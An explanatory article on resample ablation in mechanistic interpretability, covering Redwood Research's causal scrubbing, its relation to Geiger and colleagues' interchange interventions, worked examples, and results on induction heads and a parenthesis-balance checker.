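# Resample ablation at Redwood Research and its use in causal scrubbing and ACDC

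## What resample ablation is and how causal scrubbing uses it

Resample ablation tests whether part of a neural network matters for a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces that part's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input, and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, argued in 2022 that resample ablation was the right way to test such explanations, and based a general testing method, causal scrubbing, on it.

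Each part of a neural network outputs a vector of numbers, called its activation, which later parts take as input. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, many parts are attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Researchers often draw a network as a computational graph, in which the nodes are computations and an edge from node P to node Q means Q takes P's output as an input. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that researchers say carries out some task.

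Researchers usually test a claim about a circuit by removing part of the model and measuring how its performance changes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the December 2022 series of posts that introduced causal scrubbing, calls this "ablate, then measure". Removing a part that is important according to the explanation should hurt performance, and removing an unimportant part should not. For example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic removed a type of attention head that continues repeated sequences and found that their models became worse at learning from earlier text in the prompt.

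"Remove" is a loose word here. The later parts of the network still need a vector to work on, so the experimenter has to supply one. Write A(x) for the activation of a part A on input x, and M(x, a) for the network's output on x when the vector a takes the place of A(x). The three common choices are then:

- Zero ablation computes M(x, 0).
- Mean ablation computes M(x, ā), where ā is the average of A's activations over a dataset.
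- Resample ablation computes M(x, A(x′)), where x′ is another input drawn at random from the dataset. The experimenter usually averages the result over many draws.

None of these replacement values depends on x, so they all remove the information A carried about x. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablated layers, points out that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different insertions. In a nonlinear network, the two can give very different results. Suppose an activation is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next step squares it, so that step always outputs 1. Mean ablation inserts 0, so the step outputs 0, which it never did before. Resample ablation inserts +1 or −1, so the output stays at 1.

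*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt ends just before a person's name, the replacement activation will also encode "a name comes next", so that information is kept. This often helps researchers set aside general grammar and isolate the choice between names. But a claim that some part of the model "does not matter" is then always relative to the inputs from which the replacements came.

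The replacement itself predates 2022. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* cites work from 2020 for it, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues were already using the same operation under the name "interchange intervention". But *The Hydra Effect* credits Redwood's team with introducing resample ablation. Redwood contributed an argument for preferring it and a procedure that turns a whole explanation into a set of replacements. By 27 October 2022, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) were recruiting researchers to use the procedure, in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues from about the same time, already contains most of what Redwood posted in December. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures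 in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation.

### Redwood's argument for resampling

People who explain how a network does a task may call one of its modules unimportant. They do not mean that the network never uses the module's activations. If that were true, an experimenter could replace the activations with enormous numbers, or with the error value NaN ("not a number"), and nothing would change. In real networks, this would wreck the output.

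Redwood Research therefore proposes a weaker reading, in which the network may well depend on the module's activations having their usual size and spread, but the activations carry no information relevant to the task. It then doesn't matter which activation occurs on which input. Resampling tests this claim by keeping the module's usual distribution of activations while cutting the link between each activation and the current input.

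Zeroing a module, or fixing its output at its mean, produces a slightly different network. This tests whether the network could work without the module, but Redwood wanted to test claims about the original network. Chan and colleagues describe three problems caused by ignoring this difference.

Zero and mean ablation can insert values that the module never produces. Zero is an arbitrary point, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges, though it uses zero ablation for its main experiments. If a module's activations lie on a ring, their mean falls in the empty middle. Chan and colleagues say zero ablation is slightly more reasonable for a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, but they add that it is rarely clear how a network handles dropout internally.

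An activation value that never occurred in training can distort the performance score in either direction. Suppose a network predicts a quantity, and its predictions are higher whenever a certain module is set to its mean activation, which is such a value. Suppose also that the module plays no part in the network's predictions on the data of interest. If those predictions tend to be too high, mean ablation raises them further, which worsens the score and makes the module look important. If they tend to be too low, the same ablation improves the score.

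The last complaint is that both methods remove variation. The network may respond quite differently to a module frozen at one value than to one that varies. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. Normally the network computes its answer from M1 and M2. When dropout removes M2, the network falls back on M3 and does almost as well. If an experimenter sets M2 to zero, or to its mean, which we can assume is also zero, the network switches to M3 in the same way. Performance barely changes, so M2 appears to have been doing nothing. If the experimenter resamples M2 instead, the network keeps using it, and performance drops because M2's signal now comes from a different input.

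Chan and colleagues call this example somewhat unrealistic, but it clearly illustrates the disagreement over ablation. Zero ablation correctly shows whether the network can do without M2, while resampling correctly shows whether the network, as it normally runs, relies on the information in M2's output. Redwood asks the second question, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask the first. They define a component's importance as the gap between the full network's performance and the best performance it could have reached without that component, which they measure by replacing the activation with whichever constant reduces performance the least. Since that constant does at least as well as zero, their method would also score M2 as close to dispensable. Their question is probably the better one for pruning a network, but Redwood's seems better for checking an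 explanation of how the network arrives at its answers.

### What resampling leaves unnatural

Each activation that resampling supplies is natural on its own, but the network as a whole may not be in a natural state, because the replaced part reflects one input and the rest of the network reflects another.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the state at the far right of the disc with the vertical coordinate of the state at the very top gives a new state r√2 from the centre. This state lies outside the disc, although each of its coordinates came from a real input. Grant and colleagues extend the result to other shapes, except boxes aligned with the axes,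 where any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others. They consider such a departure harmless if later computations ignore it, and harmful if it activates a pathway that is dormant on natural inputs. Which of these applies depends partly on the claim the experimenter wants to make.

Li and Janson measured the effect. They distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. "Deletion" removes information about the current input. "Spoofing" introduces wrong information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one, or can conflict with information from the untouched parts and make later activations incoherent. They ablated the components of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, one at a time on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with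 the right name. For the median component, the loss increase under the best constant was 17.7% of the increase under resampling, 33.0% of the increase under mean ablation and 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation.

These methods all delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond what the best constant replacement causes to spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads the rest of the network. By that measure, spoofing accounts for about four fifths of the damage from resampling a typical component. Mean ablation did less damage than resampling, which doesn't fit well with the idea that natural values disturb a network least.

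The figures count against Redwood's resample ablation mostly as a measure of how important a component is, and much less as a test of the claim that a component is irrelevant. If the task does not depend on which of its usual activations a module sends, a resampled activation cannot cause spoofing, and the loss should stay the same. A rise in loss, whether from deletion or spoofing, is therefore evidence against the claim that the module is irrelevant.

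Resampling can also mark a part of a network as important when it holds no information about the answer. Suppose one part outputs s, some property of the text that has no bearing on the answer, and another part outputs the answer minus s. The next step adds the two outputs, so s cancels. Resampling the first part replaces s with s′, and the output is then off by s′ − s. Redwood's two ways of putting the claim give different results here, because the activation contains nothing relevant to the task, but the network does depend on its matching the current input. Resampling arguably tests the stricter claim, that the network doesn't depend on this match. An explanation that leaves out the cancellation is therefore missing something the network needs.

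### From single replacements to whole explanations

Causal scrubbing applies resampling to an entire explanation at once. The researcher starts with a dataset D and a function f whose average over D they want to explain. Usually f is the network's loss, which is low when the network predicts well, and in that case the inputs in D include the correct labels.

A hypothesis has three parts, written (G, I, c). G is a computational graph of the network that computes f exactly on every input in D. Researchers may rewrite G in any form, such as by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the results stay the same. I is the interpretation, a usually much simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand. The correspondence c maps each node of I to its own node of G, and every edge in I must have a matching edge in G. Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a counterpart in I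 is unimportant.

In Redwood Research's worked example, each input consists of three numbers and a label, (z1, z2, z3, y). The network has nodes A, B and C, which feed into a node D, and the loss compares D with y. In the interpretation, A′ tests whether z1 is greater than 3, B′ tests whether z2 is greater than 3, and D′ is true if at least one of the tests succeeds. The correspondence pairs A′ with A, B′ with B and D′ with D. Node C and z3 have no role in the interpretation.

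If this interpretation is right, two kinds of replacement should not change the loss. First, an experimenter can replace an important activation with its value on any input that the interpretation treats as equivalent at that node. For example, the inputs (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) both make A′ true, because 5 and 8 exceed 3, so A's activations are interchangeable. Both inputs also make D′ true, so D's activations are interchangeable too. B's are not, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. Second, the experimenter can replace anything unimportant with its value on any input. This applies to C, to z2 and z3 where they enter A, and to z1 and z3 where they enter B.

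The number z1 thus matters on its way into A and is irrelevant on its way into B. To treat the two routes differently, the experimenter needs a separate copy of the input for each path through the network. Rewriting the graph in this way is called treeification, because the result branches like a tree. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, a later Redwood paper, write it out for a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to its input:

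G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

Four paths lead from the input to the output, so the treeified version takes four inputs:

G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

The two functions agree when all four inputs are the same x. Changing only x3 changes what f0 passes to f1, but not f0's direct contribution to the output. In a treeified graph, replacing an activation amounts to replacing all the copies of the input upstream of it.

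The causal scrubbing algorithm makes as many of the permitted replacements as it can on every run. It works backwards from the output and draws a fresh input at each step. In the example, one run might go as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a reference input, say (5, 6, 7, True), for which D′ is true.
2. To fill in D, it draws an input on which D′ is also true, say (8, 0, 4, True).
3. On that input A′ is true and B′ is false. For A the algorithm draws an input with z1 above 3, say (4, 1, 1, True). For B it draws one with z2 no greater than 3, say (7, 2, 5, True). For C any input will do, say (1, 2, 9, False).
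4. A keeps the value z1 = 4 and takes its z2 and z3 from a random input. B keeps z2 = 2 and takes its z1 and z3 from another random input.
5. The network computes A, B, C and D from these pieces, and the loss compares D with the label True.

The resampled inputs need not keep any of the numbers 5, 6 and 7. B receives a 2 where the reference input had a 6, which would have flipped B's test. The hypothesis allows this because D′ stays true either way. Averaging over many runs gives the scrubbed expectation, which the researcher compares with the ordinary average of f over the dataset. If the two are close, the hypothesis passes. The recursion doesn't have to build the tree explicitly, but it visits the paths one by one, so in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. By default, all the unimportant inputs to a given node come from a single random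 draw, and this choice can affect the score.

### How much randomness a hypothesis permits

Chan and colleagues prove a result that makes "as many replacements as possible" precise. The algorithm can be viewed as choosing a set of inputs, one for each copy of the input in the treeified graph. At every node of the interpretation, the incoming values have the same joint distribution as they would if the whole interpretation ran on a single input from the dataset. The algorithm's way of choosing the set has the highest entropy of all those that satisfy this condition, meaning that it is the most random and removes every correlation between the copies that the hypothesis does not require.

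The proof moves down the tree from the output, one node at a time. Let v be the value of a node in the interpretation, u the values coming into it, and w the values on the other branches. Because u determines v, the entropies obey

H(u, w) = H(v, w) + H(u) − H(v) − I(u; w | v)

The condition on the nodes fixes H(u) and H(v), and the previous step already maximized H(v, w). The last term measures how much information u and w share once v is known. The algorithm chooses u at random given v, independently of w, so this term is zero and the total is at its maximum.

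In the example, suppose z1 and z2 are nearly always equal in the dataset. After scrubbing, the z1 that enters A and the z2 that enters B will still tend to fall on the same side of 3, because D′ takes the results of both tests as input and the algorithm preserves their joint distribution, but they are otherwise unrelated. Resampling a single component breaks correlations as a side effect, whereas here breaking them tests part of the hypothesis, which claims that the network needs only the correlations it specifies.

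Passing the test is still weaker evidence than it may seem. The correspondence c pairs up nodes but doesn't specify how an activation encodes a value, so the algorithm checks only that inputs the interpretation groups together are interchangeable. If two features coincide on every input in the dataset, they produce the same groups, and scrubbing cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. The matching must also be exact. If a component tracks a continuous quantity, the algorithm won't swap two inputs on which that quantity is almost equal, and if no other input in the dataset matches exactly, it has nothing to swap in.

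A false hypothesis can also pass when the effect of one omission hides the effect of another. Redwood Research describes a network that relies on a rule of thumb and has other circuits that suppress the rule where it does not apply. On data where the rule always applies, those circuits only hurt performance. If a hypothesis omits them, causal scrubbing resamples their activations, and the rule works better than it does in the intact network. This gain can offset the loss from resampling another mechanism that the hypothesis also missed. Redwood proposed letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever that would change the score most.

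## How resample ablation relates to interchange interventions

An interchange intervention, like resample ablation, replaces the activation of part of a network with its activation on another input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues used interchange interventions in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* in June 2021, about a year and a half before the causal scrubbing posts. They made the swap in both the network and an explanation of it, then checked whether the two gave the same answer.

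Their method draws on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one. The researcher writes an algorithm that the network might be running as a small causal model with variables a person can understand. The researcher then searches for places in the network that might hold those variables, and uses interchange interventions to test each proposed pairing of a variable with a place.

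### Making the same swap twice

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network N that adds three digits, x, y and z. The proposed explanation C first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Suppose a researcher suspects that N stores S at location L.

The test needs two inputs. The base is the input on which the network runs, and the source supplies the replacement value. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, it goes as follows:

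1. In the explanation, S takes its value from the source, 4 + 5 = 9, and z keeps its value from the base, 3. The output is 12.
2. In the network, the experimenter replaces the activation at L with the one it has on (4, 5, 6). Everything that does not depend on L still runs on (1, 2, 3).
3. If L holds x + y, and the network uses it as the explanation says, the network also outputs 12.

A different output would suggest that L holds something else. If L held only x, and y reached the output by another route, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L held the whole sum and the network copied it straight to the output, the result would be 15.

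For a base b and a source s, the condition is

C(b, S(s)) = N(b, L(s))

The 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs to check. If the condition holds for every pair, and a similar condition holds for the place that stores z, then C is a causal abstraction of N. The researcher doesn't have to specify how L encodes the sum, because running the source input produces the matching values in both C and N.

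The same test can expose a weakness of probing, in which researchers train a second model to predict a quantity from a network's activations. A probe may find z at L even if the network never uses that information, whereas swapping the activations at L reveals only information that later computations use.

Real networks rarely satisfy the condition on every pair, so researchers report a proportion. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the explanation give the same output:

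IIA = P[C(b, S(s)) = N(b, L(s))], with b and s drawn at random

If L held only x, the explanation would output x′ + y′ + z and the network would output x′ + y + z, where primes mark values from the source. These agree only when y′ = y, so with uniformly random digits the accuracy would be 10%. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing, and the accuracy is how often the explanation and the network agree on ordinary inputs.

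In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a difficult artificial dataset, a classifier based on the language model BERT scored 88% and an older type of network, an LSTM, scored 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT classifier partly followed the tree-structured logic that had generated the dataset's labels, but revealed no such structure in the LSTM.

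### One replacement with two names

The part of an interchange intervention performed on the network is M(x, A(x′)) in the notation used earlier for ablation, where x is the base and x′ is the source. Redwood calls this same replacement resampling ablation.

Geiger's group published the technique first. Their 2021 paper cites their own 2020 work as its source, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used it in training to give a network a chosen causal structure. The related-work section of Chan and colleagues' draft covers earlier ablation studies and causal tracing, which adds noise to a network's activations and then restores some of them. It does not mention Geiger's papers. A member of Redwood's team later said that they had known Geiger's work well but forgotten to cite it, and that they had thought their own method importantly different.

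Chan and colleagues use the term "resampling ablation" more broadly than Geiger and colleagues do. In describing causal scrubbing, Geiger and colleagues use the term for swaps in which the base and source inputs agree on a variable of the explanation. Chan and colleagues also use it for replacing an unimportant activation with its value on any input.

### What causal scrubbing does differently

An interchange intervention can use a source input that changes a value in the explanation, and it tests whether the network's output changes to match. But causal scrubbing makes only swaps that leave every value in the explanation unchanged, and it tests whether the network performs as well as before.

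In the addition example, causal scrubbing could replace L's activation on (1, 2, 3) only with its activation on an input where x + y is also 3, such as (0, 3, 9). The output should then stay at 6. If L held only x, the output would be 0 + 2 + 3 = 5, so this swap would also expose the mistake. But causal scrubbing would never use (4, 5, 6) as the source for L and check whether the output changes to 12.

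The experimenter therefore doesn't need to intervene on the explanation, which only determines which inputs are interchangeable. This lets an explanation with True or False outputs account for a network's loss, which is a continuous number. It also means that causal scrubbing never checks the explanation's outputs. In the earlier example, D′ is true if z1 or z2 is greater than 3. If a researcher mistakenly makes D′ true when neither number is greater than 3, the inputs still fall into the same two groups, so causal scrubbing makes the same swaps and gives the same score. An interchange test that compared D′ with the network's output would reject the reversed version.

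The scores also differ. Causal scrubbing compares the network's average performance before and after the swaps, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs one run at a time.

Causal scrubbing also works on the treeified graph, where each path has its own copy of the input, so it can mix more inputs in a single run. Suppose A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed D. In the ordinary graph, an experimenter can take B's activation from one input and C's from another, and D then depends only on those two inputs. Treeification separates B's direct route to D from its route through C, so C can combine B's activation on one input with A's on a second, while D directly receives B's activation on a third. Some explanations may fail only when inputs are mixed in this way.

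Causal scrubbing can take exponential time, whereas an ordinary interchange run takes time proportional to the size of the two graphs. Running interchange tests on every combination of nodes that one could swap would also take exponential time. Checking a modest random sample of these combinations is probably enough in practice, but it could miss a failure that occurs only with a rare combination.

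A member of Redwood's team described treeification as a way to state more precise hypotheses, and disputed the idea that it makes causal scrubbing stricter. With separate paths, a researcher can say that an attention head matters only to one particular head in the next layer. Redwood also encourages researchers to rewrite the network's graph in other ways, such as by splitting a head's output into a predicted part and an error term, because the usual division into heads may not be the right one. The worry about unlimited rewriting is that a hypothesis about the rewritten graph may no longer be a precise claim about the original computation. The Redwood researcher saw the graph mainly as an aid to reasoning, but agreed that some applications would need to restrict the rewrites.

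Both tests are limited because they check only the final output, while full causal abstraction also requires the intermediate values to match after every intervention. Neither test will therefore detect an invented mechanism in an explanation if the mechanism has no effect on the output. Small inaccuracies can also grow on the way to the output. For example, if a network simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, with 64-bit numbers, an explanation that describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers would fail both tests after enough steps, even though it is nearly right at each step.

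### Explanations on which the tests disagree

Neither test is always stricter than the other. For example, an explanation can treat everything as relevant by having one node for each node of the network, with each node storing all the values that come into it. No information is lost, so two inputs are interchangeable only if they are identical wherever the network reads them. Causal scrubbing then has nothing to swap, so the loss stays the same and the explanation passes on any network. An interchange test rejects it because the explanation outputs a stored copy of the input instead of the network's answer.

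The Redwood researcher replied that causal scrubbing doesn't need to be restricted to swaps that preserve the explanation's values, and that nobody had yet written up a version without this restriction. In the published method, though, a perfect score means little unless we know how many swaps the hypothesis permitted.

Early interchange tests had a different gap, because they swapped only one variable of the explanation at a time. Consider a network with five nodes, each of which tests whether the input x lies between 5 and 10. The network outputs True if at least three of the five tests succeed. A false explanation describes the nodes like this:

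| Node | What it really tests | What the explanation says it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 ≤ x ≤ 10 | x ≥ 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 ≤ x ≤ 10 | x ≤ 10 |
| 5 | 5 ≤ x ≤ 10 | 5 ≤ x ≤ 10 |
| Output | at least 3 of 5 are true | at least 4 of 5 are true |

Swapping one node never changes the network's output, because the other four determine it. It never changes the explanation's output either. If the base is between 5 and 10, the four remaining nodes are all true, which is enough. If the base is below 5, only nodes 3 and 4 are true, so one swap leaves at most three true, which is too few. The same holds for a base above 10, where only nodes 1 and 2 are true. The network and the explanation therefore agree after every single-node swap, and the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

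Causal scrubbing catches the mistake. Suppose the input is 1, 7 or 18, with equal probability. The network outputs True only for 7, so its average output is 1/3. The scrubbed average works out as follows:

- For a base of 1, the explanation makes nodes 1 and 2 false, and 1 is the only input on which they are false, so both stay false in the network. Node 5 also stays false. At most two nodes can be true, and the output is False.
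- For a base of 18, the same argument applies to nodes 3, 4 and 5, and the output is again False.
- For a base of 7, nodes 1 and 2 can each take their activation from 7 or 18, since both inputs are at least 5. In the network, the node is true on 7 and false on 18. Nodes 3 and 4 can each draw on 1 or 7, with the same even odds. Node 5 stays true, so the output is True if at least two of the other four are. That happens in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 of the 16 equally likely cases.

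The scrubbed average is 1/3 × 11/16 = 11/48, or about 0.23, well short of 1/3.

An interchange test can find this error without treeification by swapping two nodes together. If the base input is 7 and nodes 1 and 2 take their values from input 1, the network still has three true nodes and outputs True, but the explanation now has three where it needs four, and outputs False. By January 2023, Geiger's group had closed this gap by allowing several swaps at once, each with its own source input.

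Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper shows how quickly the number of tests grows. It describes a network that takes two pairs of shapes and computes whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three possible shapes in each of four positions, there are 81 inputs. Swapping one intermediate variable gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs, and swapping both variables from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues set the network's weights by hand to match the explanation, and the network passes every test.

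### When an average hides the error

Redwood Research devised a game in which a false hypothesis makes a network look far better than it is. The input is a number and a mode, which is EASY or HARD with equal frequency. The network must either guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled code that it cannot compute, or answer "I don't know", which scores 0. In EASY mode, a right guess scores 2 and a wrong one scores −1. In HARD mode, a right guess scores 10 and a wrong one scores −20.

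The network's best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode. Half its guesses are right, so its expected score is

½ × (½ × 2 − ½ × 1) + ½ × 0 = 0.25

The hypothesis correctly says that the network guesses in EASY mode, but wrongly says that it gives the right answer in HARD mode. Causal scrubbing may replace any input with another on which the hypothesis predicts the same answer. For a HARD input whose correct bit is 1, half of the replacements are HARD inputs, on which the network answers "I don't know". The other half are EASY inputs on which it happens to guess 1. The scrubbed network therefore gives the right answer to half of the HARD questions and never gives a wrong one. In EASY mode, half of its guesses turn into "I don't know". The expected score becomes

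½ × (½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0) + ½ × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 0.125 + 2.5 = 2.625

The hypothesis itself has supplied the missing answers, through the choice of replacement inputs.

Anyone who treats a large change in either direction as a failure would notice a jump from 0.25 to 2.625, but the size of the jump depends on the payoffs. If a right answer in HARD mode scored 0.5 instead of 10, the network's best strategy and its score of 0.25 would stay the same, and the scrubbed score would be ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.25. The false hypothesis would then pass perfectly, although half of the network's answers had changed. Comparing the answers input by input would reveal the error under either set of payoffs.

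Redwood preferred averages partly because matching each output would require explaining any noise in the network's behaviour, even for a randomly initialised network that does nothing interesting. When a reader suggested comparing the outputs as well, one of the developers replied that fewer false hypotheses would pass, but some still would. Suppose a network adds three components, two computing sin(x) and one computing −sin(x). An explanation with a single sin(x) component gives the right output on every input but leaves out two components that cancel. The developer still thought that a hypothesis which does well on one measure and badly on all the others has probably been fitted to that measure. For that reason, checking individual outputs as well as the average seems worthwhile, at least where the network makes many mistakes that could offset one another.

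### Causal scrubbing as a case of causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), an early version of the 2025 paper, listed circuit-based explanations among the special cases of causal abstraction. The published version adds causal scrubbing to the list and defines recursive interchange interventions, in which the replacement value comes from a run that already contains replacements. These let Geiger and colleagues write out the whole scrubbing algorithm without building a tree.

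They classify causal scrubbing as a form of ablation, which they describe with a causal model of three variables: the input X, the output Y, and a switch Z that records whether the experimenter has ablated anything. Y is the network's normal output when the switch is off, and the behaviour that should survive ablation when it is on. An ordinary circuit test cuts only the connections outside the circuit, whereas causal scrubbing also makes replacements inside it.

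The researcher's explanation is not one of these three variables. Causal scrubbing uses it only to select sources, so Geiger and colleagues conclude that the method establishes no correspondence between interventions on the explanation and interventions on the network. Passing the test shows that the behaviour survives the swaps the hypothesis permits, which is weaker than showing that the network runs the proposed algorithm. The backwards explanation above, for example, passes because it permits the same swaps as the correct one.

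They describe the score less exactly, as the proportion of runs in which the scrubbed network gives the expected output. That works for a measure such as accuracy, but Redwood usually averages a continuous loss, and two networks can have the same average loss while giving different outputs on many inputs.

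## What the causal scrubbing experiments found and how much the sampled inputs mattered

Redwood Research first tried causal scrubbing on two small transformers for which it had plausible explanations. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads, in which the researchers studied induction heads, the heads that continue repeated sequences. The other was a network that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Both explanations turned out to omit much of what the networks were doing.

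### Induction heads

The language model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text mentions Mr. Dursley and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head at the second "urs" attends to (takes information from) the token that followed the first "urs", and so predicts "ley".

An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. How well the query at the current position matches the key at an earlier one determines how much the head attends there, and the value is the information it then copies. According to the standard explanation of induction:

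- The value at the first "ley" comes straight from the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model.
- The query at the second "urs" also comes straight from the embedding.
- The key at the first "ley" comes from a "previous-token head" in the first layer, which copies "urs" forward by one position. The key therefore matches the query.

Redwood's researchers tested their hypotheses on passages of web text. They scored only the predictions that followed tokens on a chosen list. After these tokens, a simple induction rule had, on average, predicted better than a rule based on the frequencies of token pairs. The researchers did not check whether induction gave the right answer in each passage, so a good explanation also had to cover the cases where induction was wrong. The same hypotheses recovered less of the loss when the researchers scored every token.

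The model's loss on the chosen predictions was 0.160. Resampling the outputs of its two induction heads raised the loss to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this gap of 0.053 it closed:

loss recovered = (0.213 − scrubbed loss) / 0.053

Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. All three together recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The separate shortfalls were 10, 21 and 49 points, so the claim about queries accounted for most of their total. That total, 80 points, is more than the joint shortfall of 65, so the low joint score doesn't require a special interaction between the claims.

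The researchers then revised the explanation several times:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads stay intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads get a simple description | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

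The first revision let every first-layer head pass information to the induction heads, but took those heads' attention patterns from an unrelated text. The second revision widened the match from one token to three, because induction heads may respond more strongly when several tokens in a row repeat.

The remaining gap came partly from three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. If "Democratic" appears several times in a passage, these heads spread their attention over all the copies, and an attention pattern taken from another text directs them to unrelated words. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91%, but this meant treating all four as black boxes.

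The final version describes the three heads more simply. The first layer receives only embeddings, so every copy of a token supplies the same information, and attending to all of them gives nearly the same output as attending to the current token alone. The researchers wrote each head's output as this simplified output plus an error term, and resampled only the error. This gave 86%, which is lower than 91% but supports a more specific claim. A further revision, which treated the previous-token head differently around quotation marks and a few common words, reached 89%.

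These hypotheses specify which paths carry information the model needs, but not what the activations on those paths represent. The 86% is therefore mainly evidence that they describe the information flow fairly well.

### The parenthesis checker

The other network classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses, and was right on 99.99% of the random strings in the test. Redwood hypothesized that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. This hypothesis recovered 93% of the loss. Adding an account of how the first two heads get their information lowered the recovered loss to 88%, adding one for the third head instead lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%.

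These percentages are not comparable with those for induction because the 0% baseline is different. In the induction study, 0% was the loss of a model with only its induction heads ablated. Here, it was the loss after the researchers shuffled the correct labels among the strings, which was 4.30, compared with 0.0003 for the intact network. The network's predictions are very confident, so a mismatched label produces a large loss.

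This makes 0% an easy baseline to beat. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a model that ignored the string and always predicted a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573. On Redwood's scale, that model would recover about 87% of the loss. The full explanation recovered 72%, with a loss of 1.22, so it did worse than a constant guess.

A member of the team later acknowledged that the write-up should have included this comparison, but still thought the result meaningful. They argued that scrubbing preserves the network's confidence even when it disrupts the answers, that confident mistakes increase the loss a lot, and that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs would probably make it much better than a constant guess. That seems likely, but it means the percentage depends on both how much the explanation gets right and how confident the network is when it is wrong.

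### One draw, many draws and the mean

A score also depends on which inputs supply the replacement activations. Write x for the input that the experimenter keeps, y for the activation from another input, and f(x, y) for the resulting loss. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- A single resampling gives f(x, y).
- Averaging over many draws gives E[f(x, y)], where E is the average over y.
- Mean ablation gives f(x, E[y]).

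Suppose the loss is (x − y)², x is 2, and y is equally likely to be 0 or 6. Resampling y gives a loss of 4 or 16, with an average of 10. Mean ablation sets y to 3 and gives a loss of 1. The difference between 10 and 1 is the variance of y. For any loss that curves upwards in y, mean ablation gives a loss no higher than the average under resampling, but a real network's loss may not curve this way.

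One draw per example is enough to estimate the average loss over a large dataset without bias, and costs no more than mean ablation. But it cannot show where the variation comes from. The total variance has two parts:

Var(f) = E over x of [variance across y] + variance across x of [E over y]

The first part comes from randomness in which inputs were sampled, and the second from real differences between the examples. To separate the two parts, an experimenter needs at least two draws for some of the examples.

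In the induction study, Redwood's researchers paired each passage with one other passage and used the same pairs in every experiment. They did this to make comparisons between hypotheses less noisy. If A and B are the losses under two hypotheses,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

An unusually disruptive partner tends to raise both losses, so much of its effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Fixing the pairs does not make either score more accurate on its own, because an unlucky set of partners would shift both scores in the same direction.

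### Sampling together or separately

An experimenter must also choose whether different unimportant parts share a replacement input. Suppose four activations are unimportant under a hypothesis, two feeding into one node and two into another. Their replacements could all come from one input, each pair could have its own input, or all four could come from different inputs. Redwood considered all three options reasonable, but each tests a slightly different hypothesis. Using separate inputs also breaks the correlations among the four activations, so it tests the stronger claim that those correlations don't matter either.

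The induction study used one partner passage for everything it resampled. The parenthesis study sampled inputs separately for different nodes, and the test of its full hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood didn't sample every activation separately, partly because researchers can divide a network into nodes in many equivalent ways, and each division would give a different test.

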